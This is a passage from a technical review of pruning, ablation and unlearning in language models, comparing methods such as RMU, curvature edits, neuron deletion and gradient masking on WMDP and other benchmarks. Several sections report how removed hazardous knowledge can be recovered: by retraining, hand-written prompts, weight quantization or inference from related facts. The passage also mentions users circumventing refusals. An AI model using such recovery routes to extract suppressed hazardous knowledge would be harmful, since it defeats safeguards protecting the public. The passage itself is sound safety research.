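The model's score fell earlier on MuSiQue than on AIME. At 40% sparsity, it had lost 37% of its MuSiQue score but only 10% of its AIME score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms stored knowledge more than reasoning. Their other large model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, doesn't confirm this. Its MuSiQue score was about the same at 50% sparsity as before pruning, although it started at only 9.4 and so had little room to fall.

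Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, using the harder mathematics problems from MATH-500 and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The table shows accuracy before pruning and at 50% sparsity, with the share lost in brackets.

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.4 → 82.4 (7%) | 73.2 → 62.4 (15%) | 54.2 → 35.8 (34%) |
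| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.4 → 65.5 (21%) | 58.7 → 42.6 (27%) | 34.2 → 21.7 (37%) |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 80.2 → 56.9 (29%) | 43.2 → 10.0 (77%) | 32.5 → 20.8 (36%) |

The two larger models lost a steadily larger share of their score on tasks where they scored lower before pruning. The smallest model lost far more on programming than on AIME, although AIME was harder for it before pruning.

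### Pruned models that can't stop

Part of the loss on long tasks has little to do with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that pruned models often reach the right answer and then keep writing until they hit the length limit. They tested pruned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on MATH-500 problems that the intact model had solved. When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. About 41% of the unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity already contained the correct answer, typically an eighth of the way through.

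The pruned models could still predict where to stop when Nguyen and colleagues gave them the intact model's reasoning. The researchers measured the probability that each pruned model assigned to the end-of-reasoning marker at the point where the intact model had stopped. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this probability was still above 92% at 60% sparsity but fell to about 4% at 70%. When the pruned models wrote their own text, they tended to fall into loops. After one repeated paragraph, the chance that the next would also be a repeat was 3% in the intact model and 28% at 50% sparsity. Quadrupling the limit on reasoning length produced at most three more correct answers in any setting.

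Nguyen and colleagues then calculated a fixed direction from the difference between attempts that finished and attempts that looped, and added it to the running sum. For the 14-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity, this restored 3.9 of the 6.0 points lost on MATH-500 and 6.7 of the 18.4 lost on AIME. A large drop in score on a hard benchmark can therefore overstate how much ability a removal destroyed. This matters for targeted ablation too, because a long task tests both whether the model can reason and whether it can finish.

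Failure to stop explains only part of the drop in accuracy. At 50% sparsity, the Llama model finished 75% of its AIME attempts, up from 70% before pruning, yet its accuracy fell by more than a third. At 60% sparsity, retraining the surviving weights of the 14-billion-parameter model raised its programming score from 37.6% to 51.8%, while the added direction raised it only to 42.9%. Pruning had apparently removed some of the ability, which only further training could restore.

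Damage from pruning can also appear on an easy task as longer reasoning, even when accuracy barely falls. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model whose accuracy fell by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. Its reasoning doubled in length on GSM8K, from 386 tokens to 799, but grew by only 16% on MATH-500 and 25% on AIME.

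Better pruning methods help up to a point. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) proposes giving SparseGPT the model's own reasoning as sample text instead of ordinary web text. *OBC-Prune* (2026) refines the choice of sample text and tests sparsities from 10% to 90%. Its method delayed the collapse in accuracy but didn't prevent it.

### Removing memorised text

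The main counterexample to the easy-task claim comes from a targeted removal. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, from reciting memorised passages. They removed directions, which are patterns spread across a whole weight matrix, rather than individual weights.

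They chose the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when someone changes the weights along a direction. A direction that many inputs use has high curvature on average. One that serves a single memorised passage may matter a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for other text, so its average curvature is low. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, record the inputs a and the gradients g, which show how the error responds to changes in the matrix's outputs.
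2. Find the main directions vⱼ in which the inputs vary and uᵢ in which the gradients vary, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers. The next table shows the effect on recitation and several tasks, with the last column corrected for guessing.

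| Task | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 97% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 60% |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% | 37% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 34% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 17% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 5% |
| Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8% | 30.4% | 13% |
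| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | none |

This pattern seems to depend more on what a task relies on than on how hard it is. The intact model was almost twice as accurate at counting objects as at ordering seven of them, yet pruning hurt counting much more. The two trivia tests are a better comparison because their starting scores were almost equal. The version that relied on memory lost about three times as large a share of its score as the version that came with the source text.

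The damage to arithmetic was also oddly specific. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, word for word, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8% in mathematics but stayed at about 26% in computer science. Merullo and colleagues found that arithmetic and recall from memory rely more on the low-curvature directions than logic does, which fits these losses. They don't know whether the model has memorised its sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that it rarely uses for anything else.

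Difficulty may still matter among tasks of the same type. When the model had to put three, five or seven objects in order, the edit changed its accuracy by +4.4, 0 and −2.4 points, respectively. This pattern fits the easy-task claim, but each version has only 250 questions, so the differences could be chance. Scores barely changed on another set of logic tasks, which involve tracking objects as people swap them, but this isn't evidence either way because the intact model was already close to guessing.

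Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off from a list of memorised passages. Balanced Subnet did less harm to arithmetic, lowering the GSM8K score only to 61.0%. But on famous quotations, which neither method had used for tuning, the model could still recite 60.0% after Balanced Subnet and 16.1% after the curvature edit. The curvature edit, which was the broader removal, removed more memorisation but harmed arithmetic more, the trade-off Greenblatt expected from a list without a natural cut-off. Balanced Subnet also lowered accuracy by about 18 points on questions about sport and on questions about adjective order, and the model often produced strings of nonsense when given a familiar passage.

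Neither method removed the memorised text completely. After the curvature edit, the model reproduced an average of 6.6 tokens exactly with the original prompts, and 13.3 when Merullo and colleagues altered the position of the prompts. They do not claim to have erased the memories, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

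## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models

Merullo and colleagues wanted to stop a model from reciting particular passages. Researchers in the wider field of machine unlearning also try to remove whole areas of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Developers usually train models to refuse such questions, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Removing the knowledge would prevent a model from revealing it even when the refusals fail.

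Studies of unlearning need to measure both how much knowledge was removed and how much ability was kept. It is easy to achieve one without the other, either by setting every weight to zero or by leaving the model unchanged.

### The WMDP benchmark and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that many later studies use for the first score. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The final version has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. On a private set of 122 sensitive biology questions, two models scored about the same as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the proxy seems reasonable.

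The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It retrains a few layers of the model to minimise

loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² on ordinary text

Here M(t) is the list of numbers that the edited model computes for token t at a chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's list. The direction u is random but stays fixed during training, c sets how far to push, and α balances the two terms. The first term pushes the numbers for hazardous text towards large, meaningless values that later layers can't easily process. The second keeps the numbers for ordinary text close to the original model's. The hazardous text came from biology papers and programming sites, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

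RMU is the standard that ablation methods have to match, although it is not an ablation itself because it switches no component off. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU and, in brackets, the share of above-chance accuracy lost. The last five rows come from MMLU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 (84%) | 75.3 → 30.7 (89%) | 74.8 → 34.0 (82%) |
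| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 (83%) | 49.7 → 29.0 (84%) | 52.0 → 30.8 (79%) |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 (97%) | 57.2 → 22.3 (all) | 50.0 → 34.3 (63%) |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 (50%) | 84.0 → 46.0 (64%) | 80.0 → 58.0 (40%) |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 (11%) | 88.9 → 84.0 (8%) | 82.6 → 81.3 (2%) |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 (4%) | 63.0 → 57.0 (16%) | 64.0 → 67.0 (none) |
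| All 57 MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 (3%) | 72.6 → 70.6 (4%) | 68.2 → 67.1 (3%) |

The overall MMLU scores suggest that the model lost little else in the removal. The removal was also fairly specific to its targets. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, and Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP chemistry questions stayed at 45.8%.

However, accuracy fell sharply in the subjects closest to the targets. In introductory virology, it fell to about chance in two models, and in Zephyr-7B it fell by a larger proportion than in hazardous biology. In college biology, which is less closely related to the targets, it fell by between 2% and 11%.

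Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. Before the removal, all three models scored higher on computer security than on college computer science, yet computer security scores fell far more afterward, contrary to the claim that easier tasks are affected less.

Li and colleagues attribute the excess to their choice of ordinary text. With only Wikipedia articles to preserve, the method can't precisely separate hazardous knowledge from related harmless knowledge. They had collected harmless biology papers to help with this, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the target tended to bring the unwanted knowledge back. This is much like Greenblatt's problem of a list with no natural cut-off, although RMU doesn't use a list.

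Removing three academic subjects from Zephyr-7B had the same effect. Removing international and professional law lowered accuracy on those subjects from 56.7% to 27.8%, and on jurisprudence, which was meant to be kept, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Jurisprudence lost 74% of its above-chance score, whereas econometrics lost only 21% when economics was removed. Removing physics lowered mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%, which the paper calls a small variation. This drop is 56% of the above-chance score, but that share is unreliable because the model started so close to chance.

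### Deleting neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used targeted ablation in the strict sense. They compared how active each neuron is on two sets of text:

score = average size of activity on text to forget / (average size of activity on text to keep + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the damaged network, and repeated this up to fifty times. Recalculating gave slightly better results than deleting everything at once. One reason they give for it is that backups may take over after a removal, as McGrath and colleagues had found.

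Researchers deleted parts of language models to reduce their ability to write code, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They measured accuracy on code and on general text by how often the model predicted the next token correctly. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, cutting accuracy on code by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by 5%. Cutting it by about 80% reduced general accuracy by 20%. General accuracy therefore fell faster as more of the coding ability was removed. The early deletions cut accuracy on code by about 7% for each 1% of general accuracy lost, and the later ones by only about 3%.

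Similarity mattered here too, as Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than programming was from general text. By contrast, removing the class "rocket" from an image classifier with a hundred classes reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, but accuracy on the other classes only fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. A model can evidently stay accurate on a task with many classes after a removal if the unwanted class is distinct.

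Pochinkov and Schoots found the abilities easier to separate in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa, which use dropout in training, than in Pythia, which doesn't. They had expected the opposite, because dropout should encourage spare copies. The result complicates the link between redundancy and failure, but the four families differ in other ways, so dropout may not be the cause.

Their check on general ability was lenient, because next-token accuracy on ordinary text can stay high while harder abilities fail, as the pruning experiments showed. They used MMLU in one test, where they deleted 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B. The share of toxic comments among 1,000 outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But this model wrote few toxic comments to begin with and was already close to guessing on MMLU.

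Li and colleagues tested a related method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, on WMDP. It weakens the weights that matter more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In Zephyr-7B, it removed 35% of the above-chance score on hazardous biology and 53% of the above-chance score on MMLU, so it harmed general knowledge more than the hazardous knowledge it targeted. The method was designed for image classifiers, and a version made for language models might do better. But Li and colleagues searched widely for good settings, and their result is some of the most direct evidence for Greenblatt's doubt that removing every suspect part would work on a realistic problem.

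### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

Targeting features should be more precise than targeting neurons. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested this approach in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, using the WMDP biology questions and two small models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. To be sure that a model knew an answer, they kept only the questions it got right in all 24 orders of the options. This left 172 of the 1,273 questions for gemma-2b-it.

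Their main example is a feature in gemma-2b-it that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature switched off, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. They then forced the feature to negative values whenever it was active. Values down to −5 had little effect, the right answer's probability fell between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%.

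The failure of zero ablation is consistent with other features also carrying the information, although the model may not have needed this feature for the question. The success of negative values is harder to interpret as removal, because a model that had lost the fact should guess, and this one gave a false answer with certainty. This seems to be what Li and Janson call spoofing, which is harm caused by the replacement value.

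Farrell and colleagues tested whether the directions of the biology features mattered. They used those features to determine when to intervene, but pushed the model's activity along the directions of random features instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more harm to performance on ordinary text, so the biology features' own directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked equally well, so the biology features served mainly to determine when to disrupt the model's activity.

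Suppressing the feature below −20 had little further effect on the answers to the question about bats, but it raised the added error on ordinary text by several orders of magnitude, although that error was still small in absolute terms. Removing knowledge of more topics requires suppressing more features. Farrell and colleagues discarded the features of gemma-2-2b-it that fired too often on ordinary text, ranked the rest by how often they fired on hazardous text, and suppressed the top 10, 20 or 50. For the same amount of knowledge removed, suppressing 10 features added less error on ordinary text than suppressing 20 or 50.

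RMU did less damage than the feature-based method on unrelated exam questions but added more error on ordinary text, so which method is better depends on the check. The exam check was also easy, because it used only MMLU questions that the intact model got right in all 24 orders of the answer choices and left out subjects where the model did poorly, such as abstract algebra. The remaining questions have the widest task margins, so they are the least likely to show damage.

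Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening on their features would have to improve a lot before the approach could compete with retraining methods. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), is more optimistic.

### Whether MMLU is too easy a check

MMLU remains the usual test of how much ability a model keeps after hazardous knowledge is removed. *ICCU* (2026) uses it to detect collateral damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still tests Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, on WMDP and MMLU, and again finds a clear trade-off between the two benchmarks.

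One weakness of MMLU is its breadth. It has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, so an average-sized subject makes up less than 2% of the total. If unlearning lowered the score in such a subject from 52% to 26%, as happened in virology, the overall score would fall by less than half a point.

MMLU can also miss damage because the model only has to choose a letter. Li and colleagues also tested SCRUB, a method that trains the model to diverge from the original on hazardous text. After SCRUB, Zephyr-7B kept 79% of its above-chance score on MMLU, but its conversation score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have thought the model was damaged but usable. With RMU, the conversation score fell only to 7.10, so there was no general collapse that MMLU had missed.

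*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It added two tests that require written answers, GSM8K and IFEval, the second of which measures how well a model follows instructions. Methods that push the model's predictions away from those of the original model, such as negative preference optimisation (NPO), did much worse than RMU on these tests, although they scored similarly on multiple choice.

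The models' internal scores for each token (logits) help explain the difference. NPO lowered the logits of all four answer letters and raised those of meaningless tokens. When asked about a risk of synthesising viral genomes, the NPO model picked a wrong letter in the multiple-choice version and repeated a fragment of text in the written one. RMU mostly changed the ranking of the four letters, but the RMU model's written answer to this question also made no sense.

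MMLU scores did reflect some of the damage. In another of Fan and colleagues' tests, the model scored 46% on MMLU after NPO and 60% after RMU. Their multiple-choice average also includes two other benchmarks, which may have narrowed the gap.

A model's answers to harmless questions can get worse when those questions appear near hazardous ones. *RA²* (2026) tested free-form answers to MMLU questions that followed a WMDP prefix. The RMU model's answers had a 28% word overlap with the original model's, compared with 44% for a method designed to protect nearby knowledge. A biology teacher who asks about a pathogen and then about something else might therefore get a poor second answer, which an ordinary MMLU test would not reveal.

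Unlearning can also damage long reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU and NPO to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and found lower accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The model's written reasoning still contained sensitive material that no longer appeared in its final answers. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that every method that changed the weights reduced reasoning ability on every part of its test. A method that disturbed the reasoning directly often made the model repeat words such as "wait".

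These results partly support the easy-task claim. A multiple-choice average can miss damage to written answers and long reasoning. But the harder tests differ from MMLU in format as well as difficulty, and a model that can no longer write fluently will fail easy written questions too. The evidence is clearer for losses on topics close to the removed knowledge, and those losses depend on subject matter.

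### Whether the other score measures removal

WMDP is also a flawed measure of how much knowledge has been removed. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. They also found 172 questions that gemma-2b-it reliably answered correctly. When they showed it only the answer options, it still chose the right one for 39 of those questions in all 24 orderings of the options.

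The questions also overlap only partly with the text used for unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) searched that text for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method that removed exactly what the cybersecurity text contains might therefore leave much of the score intact, so a method that brings the score down to chance has probably suppressed the whole subject.

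A model can score low on a test of hazardous knowledge even when its weights haven't changed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) kept the weights of Zephyr-7B fixed and redirected its activations as it ran. Accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, a loss of 92% of the above-chance score, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. This is an excellent removal by the two usual scores, although the weights still contained everything they had before.

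### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the RMU models' activity to look for remaining knowledge, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answer to one question in each field also failed. But Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that other researchers had since extracted hazardous information from RMU models with hand-written prompts, so the linear probes had missed knowledge that remained, as they did after linear erasure.

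Training a model again on the removed material is a stronger test of whether the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on the hazardous cybersecurity text, and its score recovered. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models treated with three common methods quickly recovered the removed facts when trained on them again. Fast recovery suggests that some knowledge remained, but the same training could also teach the facts to a model that had lost them, and nobody knows how fast that model would learn.

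Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining didn't include:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two sets, T and V.
4. Retrain the model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't tell you whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. So if unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on T could teach the model T but would leave it guessing on V. If the answers to V come back, they must have been in the weights all along. Retraining on T can recover V because the unlearning method hid both in the same way, so undoing this for T tends to undo it for V.

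The test is based on a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells you about another. In other words, someone who studied the edited weights would learn nothing about whether the answer was 1948 or 1949.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three methods: RMU, training that raises the model's error on the facts, and training on wrong answers. They used three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training: years of events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They trained on 628 facts and tested on 157. They measured

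recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

When unlearning had reduced accuracy on the knowledge to be kept by no more than 5%, the recovery rate on these facts was at least 88% for every method. This figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, so most of the knowledge had survived by either measure.

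Retraining might have taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests, such as picking the longest option. That could explain part of the result on WMDP, but not the result on years, where all the options are the same length.

Deeb and Roger also ran a control with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so retraining had taught it almost nothing about the birthdays in V. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a different result on TOFU, a common but less carefully controlled benchmark of invented authors. A model that had never trained on the "forgotten" facts still answered a considerable share of them correctly, perhaps because it could infer them from similar facts in its training data.

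Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the set of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, but accuracy on V after retraining was still high. The model still held the facts it was supposed to lose, even though it could no longer use its general knowledge in the test.

The test can miss knowledge that the model still has. If a method hid every fact in a different way, undoing the hiding for T might not undo it for V. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by training a model to hide some random birthdays but not others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge even when the hiding is fairly selective. The test can't be used for skills such as programming, because a skill can't be divided into independent facts.

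Later work has added detail without overturning these findings. Fan and colleagues retrained their twelve unlearned models on either the hazardous text or unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the sentiment of reviews. Hazardous knowledge came back more strongly after retraining on the hazardous text, but some also came back after retraining on the unrelated tasks. School mathematics doesn't teach virology, so this is further evidence that the knowledge was still in the models. Methods designed to withstand retraining generally did better, with one exception.

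Even rounding the weights to save memory can undo unlearning. In a test on the contents of books, Fan and colleagues found that a model treated with NPO scored 2.1 on the knowledge it was meant to forget, and 30.3 after they stored its weights with 4 bits each. However, the same rounding made no difference to the WMDP scores after NPO.

### Facts that follow from other facts

A model may also infer a removed fact from others that it retains. Suppose the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother has been removed, but the model retains the facts that Anna is Beth's mother and Beth is Clara's mother. It can combine these two facts to recover the third. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) argues that most evaluations miss this because they test only the removed fact itself.

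*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes such a chain as a path P and defines the model's confidence in it as that of its weakest link:

confidence in P = smallest confidence in any fact t on P

Each path therefore works only if the model knows every fact on it (an AND gate), and the model can deduce the target fact if any one path works (an OR gate). To remove the target fact permanently, a researcher must remove at least one fact from every path, and those facts may be harmless and useful. In the example, the model would have to forget who somebody's mother is. Some collateral damage is unavoidable, however well the researcher selects components.

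*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models using multi-step questions. Removed facts often leaked out through other lines of reasoning and were often easy to retrieve. Multi-step questions sometimes recovered more than direct ones. The test covers explicit facts. Language models wrote and judged its questions, which may have introduced some errors.

In one study, having many connections apparently made a fact easier to disrupt, the opposite of what we would expect if these paths were the main reason that facts survive. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) measured how entangled each fact is with the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, the models recalled more entangled facts more often (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After unlearning, this relationship reversed. The study tested only two unlearning methods, on facts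 about Harry Potter and US senators.

### Suppression or spare copies

RMU and similar methods kept the models useful but left most of the unwanted knowledge in place, as the missed-copies claim predicts. The evidence that redundant copies caused this is much weaker.

RMU's formula rewards the model for scrambling its activity on hazardous text and contains no term for erasing anything. A model can satisfy the formula by learning to recognise the topic and then disrupting its own processing, while the knowledge stays in layers that RMU never changed. Farrell and colleagues cite supporting work by Arditi and Chughtai, who restored a large part of the lost knowledge by undoing one simple change in an RMU model's activity.

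Spare copies also explain the timing poorly, because accuracy was low until the model had some retraining. If intact copies had survived and still reached the output, the model should have answered correctly right after unlearning, as it does when backups take over through self-repair. More likely, something was blocking the knowledge and retraining removed the block.

Deeb and Roger's experiment with selective hiding shows that blocking is enough to produce this result, even without spare copies of the facts. They first taught the model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. The facts therefore remained in the first half, and they came back.

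One result from Deeb and Roger leaves some room for redundancy as an explanation. When the facts were random birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25%, so these methods removed nearly all of the information. The same methods failed on facts from the original training, perhaps because such a fact may appear there hundreds of times in different wordings and be stored in several places, whereas the birthdays appeared in only a few forms. Deeb and Roger suspect instead that a short round of training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Both explanations fit, and the third method, RMU, had a high recovery rate even on the birthdays.

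An experiment that deleted components and then retrained the model on independent facts would separate the two explanations better. Deleted neurons can't store anything, so if the model recovered the other facts, they must have been stored elsewhere. Pochinkov and Schoots thought deletion was more likely than other methods to eradicate an ability, but the cost kept them from retraining their models. Another option is to control what the model learns and where it is stored, by filtering the training data or using gradient routing, which confines what the model learns from chosen data to known weights.

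## Training a model to keep unwanted knowledge in known weights

The earlier ablations began by searching a finished network for parts to remove, and that search caused much of the trouble. A developer who controls training can avoid it by choosing in advance which weights will learn from hazardous text, then deleting those weights at the end. The developer still has to find the hazardous text in the training data. Selection recall should be high by design, so if a wanted ability disappears too, it probably relied on the unwanted knowledge or shared its weights.

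### Gradient routing

The usual training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would change the error. It works backwards from the output and then adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments, depending on the example. For any part v of the network,

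routed gradient at v = sum over the parts u that v feeds into of α × (routed gradient at u) × (effect of v on u)

The researcher chooses α for each example and each connection. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. If α is 0, the network learns nothing from that example through that connection. The network still uses all its parts to make the prediction, so routing changes only where the network learns.

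To remove knowledge, Cloud and colleagues used three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers before training.
2. Train on all the text. On selected tokens in unwanted text, cut the learning rate of those layers' original neurons, sometimes to below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. Other text trains both kinds normally.
3. Delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

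The researchers tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than leaving the labelled stories out of training, even after each model was retrained on 64 unwanted stories. When all of them were labelled, leaving them out worked best after retraining. Routing then did no better than RMU, after adjusting for the general damage routing caused. That damage grew with the amount of text routed.

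Routing can work better than omission because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on labelled stories builds features for forests in the new neurons. When the model then trains on an unlabelled forest story, those features are already active and help to predict it. This reduces the error, so the original neurons have less to learn.

Absorption raises selection recall, but it can also produce false positives. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single number in a larger model's running sum. The tokens most closely aligned with that number later included "Sacramento", which helps someone remove everything about California, but also "Oregon" and "Texas". Deleting the number might therefore remove some knowledge of other states.

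The damage was severe in their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the error on hazardous biology text by 1.69 (from 2.60) and raised it even more on ordinary web text, by 1.94 (from 2.93). The removal looked specific only after further training. The researchers trained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text, then tried to restore its biology knowledge with two hazardous documents. The remaining increase in error was 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text.

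### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. The earlier version blocked gradients partway through the network, which also changed what the remaining weights learned, and it still let unwanted text alter the weights that carry the neurons' outputs onward.

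Their main experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. An automatic classifier had sorted the articles by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text.

| Text | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
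| A random 10% of the other articles | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining articles | All | All |

The second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero at the end.

They compared this method with two ways of filtering the training data. A weak filter left out the biology articles, and a strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A compute penalty of 38% in the table means that ordinary training on all the text would have reached the same error with 38% less computing. The last column shows how much biology text it took to bring the error on biology back to that of a model trained on all the text.

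| Method | Culture, geography, history | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million tokens |

The filters have negative penalties on distant subjects because those models used the saved computing to train on more general text. RMU, which is applied to a finished model, needed only 13 million tokens of retraining, about a seventh as many as masking.

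This is evidence against a simple version of the missed-copies claim. The removal did little general damage to the network but left very little knowledge of biology, which the network was slow to relearn. A weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models whose original training they had stopped early, when their general error matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its error fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially hidden.

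The collateral damage was almost eight times as large in neighbouring subjects as in distant ones. Part of it seems unavoidable, because biology articles evidently help a model learn medicine. Even the weak filter, which kept every medical article, had a penalty of 7%. The other 31 points come from the masking, perhaps because the reserved weights absorbed biological content from medical articles.

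The 99% figure overstates what the ablation did. The model already had an 85% penalty on biology before the reserved weights were deleted. It had never learned the subject well, probably because so few weights were free to learn it. In a variant with 256 reserved neurons and fewer restrictions on the shared weights, the penalty on biology was 30% before the ablation and 88% after. This result is better evidence that deleting chosen weights can remove knowledge a model had learned, although the removal was less complete.

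### When labels are missing

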